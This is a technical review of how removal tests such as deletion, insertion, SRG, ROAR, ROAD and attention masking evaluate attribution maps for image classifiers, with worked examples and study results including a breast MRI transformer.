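They divided each image into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 patches. On a 224 by 224 pixel input, each patch covers from about 2,000 pixels down to about 10. They tested two ResNet50 networks that were trained differently. Five fillings, four patch counts and two networks make forty settings, and they ran each on 100 images.

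In every setting they ranked saliency, integrated gradients, gradient times input, LRP and a random order, along with versions of saliency and integrated gradients that average over noisy copies of the image. The settings produced 17 different rankings when the most important patches were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first. Seven entries can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so the settings agree to some extent. The number of rankings is also a coarse measure of disagreement, because a swap between the two worst methods counts as much as a change of winner. But the winner did change between settings, as three of the methods show.

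| Filling | Removed first | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | most important | integrated gradients | LRP | saliency |
| Training image | least important | LRP | saliency | integrated gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting | most important | LRP | saliency | integrated gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting | least important | integrated gradients | LRP | saliency |

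Anyone who wanted to promote integrated gradients could choose the first or the last row, and either would look like an ordinary evaluation. The two middle rows agree even though they differ in both filling and removal order. Blücher and colleagues explain this pattern starting from the random order.

### How well the network copes with random holes

Blücher and colleagues measure how reliable a setting is by removing patches in a random order and averaging the network's output. They call this average the R-OMS score, for "reference out-of-model-scope". The higher the score, the more patches can be removed while the network still recognises the original class. When the score is low, the output collapses after a few removals, whichever patches they were.

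To find out what affects this score, Blücher and colleagues varied one choice at a time and measured how much the score changed. Their summary figure for the spread was 0.188 for the filling, 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the patches. Diffusion inpainting gave the highest scores. With the training-image filling, the output fell steeply, although every pixel in that filling comes from a real photograph. They think the pasted pixels contradict the remaining ones, so the network can no longer use what is left of the original.

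Using more patches improves the network's performance with some fillings and worsens it with others. When the filling is the mean colour, the histogram colour or a training image, the network performs better with a few large patches than with many small ones. If a 224 by 224 pixel image is divided into 25 square patches and a random half of the image is replaced, the borders between original and filling total roughly 900 pixels. With 5,000 patches, they total more than 15,000. The small patches create artificial edges across the whole image and interrupt every object in it, while the large ones leave whole regions intact.

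Inpainting benefits from small patches for much the same reason. A hole three pixels wide has original pixels close by on most sides, and continuing their colours gives a nearly correct result. A hole 45 pixels wide may cover a dog's head, and the inpainter has to invent something meaningful in its place. Small patches therefore make the test unreliable with grey squares but not with inpainting, so an evaluator can't choose a sensible patch size without knowing how the patches will be filled.

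The shape of the patches matters less, but its effect also depends on the filling. Blücher and colleagues compared squares with superpixels and with patches from the Segment Anything Model, which cuts an image along the outlines of its objects. Object-shaped patches raised the random-order score for the three simple fillings, possibly in part because the outline of a grey, goldfish-shaped hole is still evidence of a goldfish. The inpainters did worse with object-shaped patches because these are hard to blend into their surroundings.

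The two networks differ only in their training. One is the standard ResNet50 from a common software library, and the other follows an improved training recipe from 2021. That recipe mixes training images, partly by pasting a rectangle from one photograph into another, so the network must learn to recognise objects with pieces missing. This probably explains why its output degrades less when a removal test deletes parts of an image. This explanation also fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that a network trained on damaged images can classify many of them. Two evaluators who both report "ResNet50, mean colour, 500 patches" may therefore have run different tests.

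Blücher and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, which can leave patches out entirely instead of filling them in. Its random-order score and internal activations were close to those with diffusion inpainting when patches were left out. The researchers see this as evidence that diffusion inpainting is a natural way to remove information. The similarity gives some support to that view because the two procedures have little in common.

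A high random-order score can mean that the network copes well with missing information, but it can also mean that the filling put the information back. A filling that restored the original pixels would leave the output unchanged and get the best possible score while removing nothing. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) shows that real inpainting can come close to this. Superpixels tend to leave thin remnants of an object along its border, and an inpainter can use them as cues. In the paper's examples, the object stayed visible after inpainting and the classifier stayed confident. Widening the hole by 8 pixels removed the object, and the confidence dropped sharply. The two explanations for a high score are hardest to tell apart when the inpainted patches are small.

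### What predicts the ranking

A choice can change the random-order score without changing how the attribution methods rank, so Blücher and colleagues examined the rankings separately. As their reference, they used the most frequent ranking, which was the same for both removal orders. They scored each setting by how closely its ranking matched this reference, giving more weight to the top places. They then calculated how strongly this agreement correlated with each property of the setting.

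| Property of the setting | Most important removed first | Least important removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Random-order score | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Number of patches | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Filling | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Network | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Sorting the settings at random typically gives correlations within 0.16 of zero.

The number of patches predicts the ranking at least as well as the filling does, although the filling changes the random-order score more than twice as much. This holds even though the comparison favours the filling. Fillings, unlike patch counts, have no natural order, so Blücher and colleagues tried every order of the five fillings and reported the highest correlation.

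One likely reason is that the number of patches affects the maps as well as the image. With 25 patches, each patch's score averages so many pixels that much of the noise in a gradient map cancels out, while with 5,000 patches most of it stays. The filling doesn't affect the order in which patches are removed, but the patch count can change that order for every method, especially the noisy ones.

The most frequent ranking is only a convention. It depends on which settings the experiment included, and it may not be correct. The correlations show which properties accompany agreement, but not which settings identify the most faithful method.

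### Deriving the symmetric relevance gain

Write R for the average output under a random order, M for the average when the most important patches go first, and L for the average when the least important go first. A faithful map gives a low M and a high L. (The first preprint of the paper has the labels "higher better" and "lower better" swapped beside the equation for these two scores, but its figure and its later formulas have them the right way round.) The map's improvement over a random order is then

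R − M with the most important patches removed first, and

L − R with the least important removed first.

R is the same for every method in a given setting, so subtracting it changes no ranking, but R does show how far a method can beat the random order on each test. Outputs lie between 0 and 1, so M can't fall below 0 and L can't rise above 1. The first improvement is therefore at most R, and the second is at most 1 − R. If the filling is so disruptive that the output collapses whatever the evaluator removes, and R is 0.1, even a perfect map can beat the random order by no more than 0.1 on the first test, but by up to 0.9 on the second.

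This explains the two middle rows in the table of three methods. R is low with the training-image filling, where removing the least important patches first separates the methods well, and higher with diffusion inpainting, where removing the most important first does. Across the settings, the average distance between the methods' curves correlated with R at 0.88 when the most important patches were removed first and at −0.92 when the least important were. Removing the least important patches first therefore separates the methods best in the settings where the network handles the altered images worst.

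Blücher and colleagues add the two improvements:

SRG = (R − M) + (L − R) = L − M.

The random-order score R cancels out, and the maximum SRG is R + (1 − R) = 1 in every setting. In the four-patch example from the first section, method A had an M of 0.35. If removing its patches from least to most important gives outputs of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.05, L is 0.64. If the random order averages 0.48, the improvements are 0.13 and 0.16, and SRG is their sum, 0.29. If it averages 0.44, they are 0.09 and 0.20, and SRG is still 0.29. A random map has the same expected average whether removal starts with the most or least important patches, so its expected SRG is zero.

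Across the forty settings, SRG produced 7 different rankings instead of 17 or 23, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less. The variance of LRP's improvement was 0.0110 on the first one-sided test and 0.0128 on the second, but only 0.0005 for SRG, which is their sum. The standard deviations were about 0.11 for each test and 0.02 for SRG. These variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two improvements, so when a change of setting lowered LRP's improvement on one test, it raised the improvement on the other by nearly the same amount.

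Blücher and colleagues finally compared methods by SRG on the standard ResNet50, with simple inpainting and 25 patches. LRP scored 0.35, saliency 0.25, integrated gradients 0.23 and gradient times input 0.05. Taking absolute values raised gradient times input to 0.19, and averaging over noisy copies of the image raised saliency to 0.30 but lowered integrated gradients to 0.12. They tested integrated gradients only with its default reference of zero. The ranking therefore applies to particular versions of these methods, because changing a method's settings can change its score by as much as the difference between two methods.

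### What the cancellation leaves in place

R disappears from the formula, but L and M are still measured on images that contain the filling. SRG stays the same when a new filling raises or lowers both averages equally, but it changes when the filling lowers M for one method and not for another.

The linear model from the previous section shows this exactly. There, the deletion and insertion outputs after any number of steps add up to f(x) + f(r), the outputs for the intact and the fully replaced input. The same therefore holds for their averages, M and L, which gives

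SRG = f(x) + f(r) − 2M.

For a given filling, the first two terms are the same for every method, so SRG ranks the methods exactly as deletion does, and its ranking depends on the filling just as deletion's does. The scores below use the same weights and input as before, and their averages include the intact input.

| Replacement value | SRG of gradient times input | SRG of saliency |
|---|---|---|
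| 0 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| −1 | −0.30 | 0.85 |

Which method wins still depends on the replacement value. Blücher and colleagues combine the two tests partly because an earlier proof shows that both have the same optimum for additive models. But that optimum also depends on the replacement value, so combining the tests can't remove the dependence.

SRG can still help with deep networks because their probabilities have a floor and a ceiling, unlike a linear model's output. When a disruptive filling pushes every method's M towards the floor, L still separates the methods, and when a mild filling keeps every L near the ceiling, M does. SRG combines the two, so it always includes a test that can tell the methods apart. This addresses the disagreement caused by scores bunching near the floor or ceiling, but not the disagreement caused by a filling that suits a particular method.

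### A second test with other fillings and methods

Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison on a ResNet50 with 10 fillings, 12 attribution methods and 14,000 explanations. The SRG ranking again changed with the filling, and they judged it as unstable as deletion and insertion on their own. They blame the first study's fillings, which in their view were all mild, keeping images fairly close to the training data but removing little information.

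That diagnosis is only partly convincing. Both studies use the mean colour, and the training-image filling was harsh by Blücher and colleagues' measure, since it made the output for the original class fall steeply. But Picard and colleagues measure how far the class scores fall overall. Pixels from another photograph may keep those scores high by providing evidence for other classes, so the same filling can be mild by their measure.

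The second study changed the methods as well as the fillings. Six methods form 15 pairs that could swap places and twelve form 66, so we should expect more changes in the ranking even if SRG works equally well. None of the six methods in the forty settings computes its map by removing parts of the image, as occlusion and RISE do. The filling those methods use may or may not match the filling of the test. To show that the fillings were responsible, someone would have to keep the first study's six methods and add the harsher fillings to its settings.

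The second study is a counterexample to the claim that SRG makes the evaluation independent of the filling, and the linear model already gives a reason to expect one. The study does not overturn the drop from 17 or 23 rankings to 7, because Picard and colleagues compare rankings across fillings but give no such count, and they did not vary the number of patches. That drop was measured for six methods on two closely related networks, with only 100 images per setting, so sampling error could explain some of the swaps between adjacent methods in all three counts. For these methods and networks, SRG is a better choice than either test alone, but an evaluator still needs to try several fillings, including disruptive ones, before calling a ranking stable.

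### Later uses of the score

A small check by Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, looks more favourable. They introduced an attribution method called Ra-NEM and calculated insertion minus deletion for it and two other methods with three fillings, on a more recent convolutional network, ConvNeXt.

| Filling | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
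| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The three methods rank in the same order in every row, and Møller and colleagues describe the ranking as stable. But three methods can be ordered in only a few ways, and the scores did change. RISE's lead over integrated gradients shrank from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur. Ra-NEM's first place is unsurprising, because its training directly optimises the area under these curves, with the same three types of filling.

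Their main faithfulness score resembles SRG, but it subtracts a deletion score with zero filling from an insertion score with blur. Each filling has its own random-order score, so a random map gets the difference between the two instead of zero. This offset is the same for every method, so it doesn't affect the ranking within one network. But it can differ between networks, which makes it risky to compare or average the scores across them.

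Other papers have adopted SRG without testing it. *LibraGrad* (2024), which improves gradient-based maps for vision transformers, defines it as the average of L and 100 − M, both in per cent. This equals 50 plus half of the original score, so a random map gets 50 instead of 0. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) applies SRG to language models and stops after removing 20% of the input. A random order should still score close to zero, but the score reflects only the two ends of the map's ranking. Scores from these two papers are not comparable with each other or with the original.

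Results from two ResNet50s may not hold for other models and datasets. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues) tested eight attribution methods on six network architectures and four datasets, and found that earlier attempts at consistent evaluation did no better than simple baselines.

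## A breast MRI classifier: removing tokens instead of painting over pixels

In the forty ImageNet settings, the choice of filling had the largest effect on how well a network handled random holes. A vision transformer doesn't need a filling, because it processes an image as separate tokens and can compute its output from only some of them. Poolpol and colleagues compared removing tokens with using three different fillings on a transformer that classifies breast scans. The best explanation beat a random order by a wide margin when they removed tokens, but only barely when they used one of the fillings.

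### The scans and the model

The data come from the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge, a public collection of 1,022 scans. Each scan shows one breast and is labeled no lesion, benign or malignant. Poolpol and colleagues used 792 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their model cuts each three-dimensional scan into flat slices. One transformer processes the slices, and a second combines the results into a probability for each label.

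The model's accuracy on the test scans was only 57%. It was right in 77% of the cases it classified as malignant, but it found only 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a weak model is still a fair test, because a faithful map should show what the model does, whether or not the model is right. This is sound, but when the model's confidence is low to begin with, it has less room to fall as parts of the scan are removed, which can make the differences between maps smaller.

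### How attention masking works

A vision transformer processes an image in these steps.

1. Cut the image into squares and turn each square into a token, which is a list of numbers that includes a code for the square's position. Add a class token, which will collect the evidence for the prediction.
2. In each layer, compute a score sᵢⱼ for how relevant token j is to token i.
3. Turn these scores into attention weights that add up to 1 for each token i: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).
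4. Update token i with information from all the tokens, weighted by aᵢⱼ.
5. After the last layer, compute the output from the class token.

Attention masking changes step 3. To remove token j, the evaluator sets every score sᵢⱼ to minus infinity. The token's weight becomes exp(−∞) = 0, and the other weights grow so that the total is still 1. If the class token gives three patches weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first patch leaves weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the patch were painted black instead, its token would keep a share of the weight and still affect the output. Tokens influence each other only through step 4, so a masked token has no effect on the output, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose replacement pixels.

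The model's weights stay the same, so the model that the evaluator tests is still the model that the map explains.

### Four ways of removing a patch

Poolpol and colleagues compared attention masking with filling pixels with three different values. They had scaled the scans to a mean intensity of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. "Black" was −10 and "white" was 10, both outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The third was the lowest intensity in the scan itself.

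They tested seven attribution methods. Last-layer attention uses the weights the class token gives the patches in the final layer. Attention rollout combines the weights from all layers to estimate how information flows from the patches to the output. Grad-SAM, GMAR and gradient attention rollout also use attention, but weight it by the gradient of a class score. The last two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of by an average gradient.

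The table gives deletion scores for the five methods that explain a particular class. Lower is better.

| Removal order | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
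| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random minus best | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.176 |

Gradient attention rollout ranks first with black filling, Grad-CAM ranks first with white and lowest-intensity filling, and the two tie with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues say the ranking depends on the filling, but the two methods' confidence intervals overlap in every column. These intervals are somewhat too wide because Poolpol and colleagues averaged the limits of the three classes' intervals, but they would still overlap if narrowed by the appropriate factor of roughly 1.7.

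The evidence that black patches reduce the separation from the random order is much stronger. The scores of the two leading methods hardly change from column to column, while the random order's score rises from 0.355 to 0.512. Blacking out random patches lowers the model's confidence about as fast as blacking out the most important ones. All the black-patch scores are close to one third, as we would expect if a few black patches made the model give the same three probabilities for every scan. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the average confidence over the three classes would be one third.

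Poolpol and colleagues conclude that methods perform much like a random order under fixed-intensity fillings. Their results support this for black, less so for white, and hardly at all for the lowest intensity, which separates the methods from random nearly as well as attention masking does. The lowest intensity in a scan probably comes from the air around the breast, which appears in every training image. Filling with an intensity inside the normal range may therefore avoid most of this problem.

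The paper also reports inconsistent scores for GMAR with attention masking. In its comparison of removal strategies, GMAR scores 0.412, with almost exactly the same confidence interval as Grad-SAM, but in its main results the two versions of GMAR score 0.445 and 0.447. The other methods have the same scores in both places. With the higher values, GMAR falls behind HiResCAM to last place, though it still beats the random order.

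Insertion with attention masking gives similar results for the top methods. Grad-CAM scores 0.637, gradient attention rollout 0.621 and the random order 0.505, where higher is better. Grad-SAM and GMAR score about 0.53, which is within the random order's confidence interval, although both do better than the random order on deletion. Over the first 30% of deletion steps, gradient attention rollout scores slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.110 against 0.117), but their confidence intervals overlap too.

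### Maps for one class and maps for all classes

The other pitfall in the study is that only some of the maps are specific to a class. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the chosen class, so it can produce different maps for "malignant" and "benign". Last-layer attention and attention rollout produce the same map for every class. Deletion records the model's confidence in one class, which gives class-specific maps an advantage that may be unrelated to how well the method traces the model's computation.

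To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues built class-agnostic versions of the gradient-based methods by averaging their maps over the three classes. They repeated the deletion test with attention masking, where the random order scores 0.512.

| Method | Class-specific map | Class-agnostic map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
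| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Last-layer attention | none | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | none | 0.413 |

The leaders' advantage of about 0.07 over last-layer attention disappeared. Grad-CAM went from joint first to last, and its confidence interval now overlapped that of the random order. GMAR's score hardly changed, which suggests that its maps contain little class-specific information.

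Besides averaging over classes, the class-agnostic versions use absolute values, whereas the class-specific methods keep only positive contributions. The switch to absolute values may explain some of Grad-CAM's decline, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that their conversion is the best. The right comparison depends on the purpose. A radiologist who asks why the model called a scan malignant needs a class-specific map, so a method that cannot provide one is at a disadvantage. Someone who wants to know whether attention or gradients better reflect the model's computation should compare maps of the same kind.

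### Missingness bias

Attention masking is one of several remedies that change how the model handles missing parts of the input instead of what replaces them. These remedies address missingness bias, in which the way part of an input is marked as missing distorts the model's predictions. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*.

They removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, painting the squares black for a ResNet-50 and dropping the corresponding tokens for a small vision transformer. Token dropping deletes the chosen tokens after position codes are added and before the first attention layer, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions. This gives the same result as masking the deleted tokens in every layer. Dropping and masking both work cleanly only when the removed patches line up with the tokens.

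When black squares covered parts of the image, the ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which fit the pattern of squares better than what was left of the photograph. Once a quarter of the image was missing, most of its predictions had little to do with the original object. The transformer usually kept its prediction or changed it to something related. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) likewise describes masked images that transformers classify correctly after discarding tokens but a ResNet-50 misclassifies.

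Sridhar and colleagues express missingness bias as a number by comparing how often the model predicts each class on altered and on intact images:

bias = Σ p′(c) · ln(p′(c) / p(c)),

where p(c) is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class c and p′(c) is the share of altered ones. If a model labels 50% of intact scans "tumor" but only 10% of altered scans, the bias is 0.1 · ln(0.2) + 0.9 · ln(1.8), or about 0.37. A bias of zero doesn't guarantee sensible predictions, because a model that guessed at random in the right proportions would also get zero.

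Jain and colleagues also tested whether the bias affects evaluation. They computed LIME maps and removed the highest-ranked squares, using four maps for each model: its own, one from a separately trained copy of the same network, one from the other architecture and a random one. On the ResNet-50, all four changed the prediction at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish the model's own map from a random one. On the transformer, the model's own map did best, followed by the map from the separately trained copy. Poolpol and colleagues later found the same loss and recovery of separation between maps on breast scans.

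The architecture accounts for part of the improvement. When Jain and colleagues blacked out squares for the transformer too, it was much less biased than the ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further. A transformer usually receives every token during training, so an image with half of them missing is also unfamiliar. They therefore trained another transformer with half of the patches missing at random. It behaved much like the original, so there was little reason to retrain in this case.

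Sridhar and colleagues fit a linear correction to a model's outputs. It replaces z, the list of class scores for an altered image, with Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction for the intact image. For three classes, this means fitting only 12 numbers. In their medical tests, the correction often left less bias than attention masking or retraining did. But the same correction applies to intact images and can change their predictions, so an evaluator who uses it is explaining the corrected model. The correction also learns to restore the original prediction even when the altered image no longer contains the evidence for it, which is awkward for a removal test because the test relies on the output falling in that case.

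### What a retrained network can learn from the holes

Remove and retrain (ROAR) tests new networks trained on images without the marked pixels, not the network that the maps explain. But Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

The retrained network may also learn from the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network trained to classify whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked area leaves a hole where the object was. The retrained network can use the hole's position to classify the image, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

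They describe this leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing tells us about another:

I(image; class) = I(image; class | mask) + I(mask; class) − I(mask; class | image).

Here "image" is the altered image and "mask" is the shape of the hole. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The evaluator wants to know only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the shape of the hole. The third term cancels the second if the hole is hard to detect. But if the hole has a uniform filling, a network can read its exact outline, and the third term is zero.

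The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the black-and-white masks from CIFAR-10. It classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. With this filling, retraining hardly affected the ranking of eight attribution methods. The rank correlation between the results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a fixed colour. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original network, which takes about 1% of the time. But ROAD is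 a simple form of inpainting, so it too may restore the evidence that was removed.

The shape of the marked region affects scores on both tests. Song and colleagues used photographs of 200 bird species to compare two random maps, one marking scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle. After they removed half of each image and retrained the network, accuracy was 71% for the scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle, although neither map used any information from the network. Blurring real attribution maps improved their scores in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD.

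### Parts with negative scores

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) traces another error to parts of the image with negative scores. Suppose a bird's wings raise the network's raw score for "kite" by 1 but raise its score for "eagle" by 2, so that the probability of "kite" falls. A map for "kite" may then give the wings a negative score, even though they count as evidence for "kite".

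ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the wings stay in the images until the end. The retrained network learns to recognise kites by their wings and its accuracy stays high, which makes the map look poor even though it was right about the original network. This may help explain why Hooker and colleagues found many popular methods no better than a random order.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scored parts of each image and removing the rest, so a good map should give high accuracy after retraining. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three small datasets, removing 90% of each image. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random, and integrated gradients was the best on one dataset and the worst on another. When they kept the highest-scored parts instead, integrated gradients came first on every dataset.

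Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the new rule works, because they expect integrated gradients to rank first on theoretical grounds. But they filled removed pixels with the same reference value that integrated gradients uses, and the linear model showed how much such a match can help. The consistent ranking may be partly due to that match.

The fastest version keeps the original network's hidden layers and retrains only the final layer, which turns internal features into class scores. It uses a tenth of the training images and a tenth as many passes through them, which together make it about 100 times faster than full retraining. Because the hidden layers are unchanged, the tested network extracts the same features from the image as the explained one, but it may weigh them differently.

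### Training once with random holes

Both the leak and most of the computation in ROAR come from training a separate network on each method's own masks. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tunes a copy of the original network once, on images with random parts missing. The missing parts do not depend on any attribution method, so their shape cannot reveal the class. During the test, the evaluator never removes a larger share of the image than was removed in fine-tuning. If that limit is 10% and a map marks 40% of the image, the evaluator removes a random quarter of the marked region.

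To check the test, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a map from an established method to get six maps in a known order of quality. They then measured how well each evaluation recovered this order when it removed the marked parts. In the table below, 1 is the correct order and −1 is the reverse.

| Dataset and original map | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Limited removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
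|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, ROAR ranked the maps in almost exactly the wrong order, with the noisiest first. Limiting the removal was enough to recover the correct order in three of the four rows, and fine-tuning made a difference only in the hardest case. A test that detects added noise may still unfairly favor one method over another, because noise also changes the shape of the marked region.

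F-Fidelity tests a fine-tuned copy of the explained network, not the network itself, but it uses the same copy for every method. Zheng and colleagues recommend first measuring how robust the original network is to random removal. In their text experiments, the networks were robust, and ordinary removal recovered the correct order without fine-tuning.

Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, had also trained a network on images with random holes, but they computed the attribution maps on that new network too, so they tested and explained the same network. This suits a developer willing to deploy the new network, but it doesn't help someone who needs to explain a network already in use.

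The extra training changed which methods did well. On photographs of food, the methods were scored by the area between the two removal curves, where a larger area is better.

| Method | Ordinary training | Training with random holes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, with signs | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Removing pixels with negative scores should raise the output, because they are evidence against the class. But on the ordinary network the output fell, which Brocki and Chung attribute to the disruption caused by the holes. On the network trained with holes, the output rose as expected, and the methods that distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it now performed best. This network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (81.5% versus 83.5%).

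### Switching off parts of a convolutional network

A convolutional network has no tokens to drop. It slides small filters over the image and needs a value at every position. ConvAD, the method in *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025), handles this by carrying the mask through the network along with the image.

1. Apply a layer's filters as usual.
2. For each position in the result, calculate what share of the filter's inputs was visible.
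3. If the share does not exceed a threshold, set the result at that position to zero and mark the position as hidden for the next layer.

Chanchal and colleagues set the threshold to zero, so a position stays active if any of its inputs was visible. ConvAD requires no training and leaves all the weights unchanged. They prove that its output is identical to the original network's when no input is missing, which is not true of LayerMask, an earlier method of the same kind. In this sense, the network being tested is still the one being explained, although ConvAD changes how it computes its output when part of the input is missing.

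ConvAD's weak point is the edges of the holes, where a filter covers both visible and hidden positions and the method cannot separate their effects. With a threshold of zero, a 3-by-3 filter also narrows the hole by one position on each side. The first layers of a ResNet-50 reduce the image to a quarter of its width, so a patch 16 pixels wide soon covers only about four positions, and two such filters close the hole. This would affect small, scattered patches most, such as those hidden in a random order.

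Chanchal and colleagues used ConvAD to find the smallest set of pixels that keeps the network's prediction. For a photograph of a platypus, some of the sets found with ordinary fillings contained no part of the animal, while the set found with ConvAD contained some of it. This makes ConvAD's result more plausible to people, but it doesn't show that the result is more faithful. As a stronger test, they pasted the sets onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. ConvAD's sets kept the prediction most often, or nearly so, across three networks and three datasets. On backgrounds taken from other photographs, the sets that met the strictest confidence requirement kept only about 20% of the predictions. These experiments did not include deletion curves, so it remains unknown whether ConvAD would separate good maps from a random order as clearly as attention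 masking does in a transformer.

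## The RISE method examined part by part: the effect of the patch grid

With attention masking, the evaluator doesn't have to choose a filling, but still has to decide which pixels to remove together. The size and position of the patches can change which attribution method scores best, even when the model, the maps and the filling stay the same.

### Four pixels and two maps

A linear model outputs 10 for a row of four pixels, which contribute 4, 0, 3 and 3. Replacing a pixel with zero subtracts its contribution. Method P scores the pixels (4, 0, 1.5, 1.5) and method Q scores them (2, 2, 3, 3).

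If the evaluator removes one pixel at a time, P's order is 1, 3, 4, 2. The outputs are 6, 3, 0 and 0, which add up to 9. Q's order is 3, 4, 1, 2. The outputs are 7, 4, 0 and 0, which add up to 11. A lower total is better, so P scores better than Q.

Now the evaluator divides the row into two patches, pixels 1–2 and pixels 3–4, and gives each patch the average score of its pixels. P's patch scores are 2 and 1.5, so pixels 1–2 are removed first and the outputs are 6 and 0. Q's patch scores are 2 and 3, so pixels 3–4 are removed first and the outputs are 4 and 0. Q wins because its output after the first removal is lower.

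| Removed at each step | P | Q | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 9 | 11 to 15 | 15 |
| Two pixels, ranked separately | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| One patch (1–2 or 3–4) | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| One patch, grid shifted by one pixel (1, 2–3 or 4) | 9 | 11 | 10 |

Totals are comparable only within a row, because the number of steps differs between rows. P's order is the best possible for single pixels, but with patches of two it does worse than a random order. P ranks the pixels correctly but gives pixels 3 and 4 only half of their true contribution. This doesn't matter when the evaluator removes single pixels, because only the order counts. When the evaluator averages scores within patches, the sizes of the scores also matter. Q spreads the contribution of pixel 1 over pixels 1 and 2, so the individual scores are wrong but their sum is correct.

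Rescaling a map can therefore change its score. Taking the square root of P's scores keeps the pixels in the same order, so the single-pixel total is still 9. But the patch averages become 1 and about 1.22, so pixels 3–4 now go first, and P's patch total falls from 6 to 4.

The second row shows that patch size differs from step size. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) describes how the original RISE test changes N pixels in each of N steps for an image N pixels wide, while some other tests remove larger and larger groups. In both cases the pixels changed in a step can lie anywhere in the image. Removing two separately ranked pixels per step leaves P ahead, and Q comes first only when neighbouring pixels are grouped. In the last row, the patches are still at most two pixels wide, but the grid starts one pixel further along, and P again has the best possible order and Q the worst.

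### Ties

Q gives pixels 1 and 2 the same score. If the evaluator removes pixel 2 before pixel 1, the outputs are 7, 4, 4 and 0, and Q's total rises from 11 to 15, which is no better than the total for a random order.

Papers usually settle ties with a fixed rule. Møller and colleagues define the removal order with "some deterministic rule" for ties, without saying which. A fixed rule makes the test repeatable, but it can still favour a map by accident. In the example, breaking ties from left to right gives Q 11, but 15 if the row and its map are both mirrored. Breaking ties at random and averaging over several runs would give 13 in both cases.

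Ties are common. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so large parts of its map can have the same score. When the evaluator removes the least important parts first, the tie rule determines where the removal begins.

### The same maps scored with two patch sizes

Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, warn that different region definitions can produce different outcomes. Poolpol and colleagues also list patch size among the choices that affect removal tests, but they varied only the replacement strategy. The forty-setting study varied the number of patches, but few others have measured the effect of the patch grid directly.

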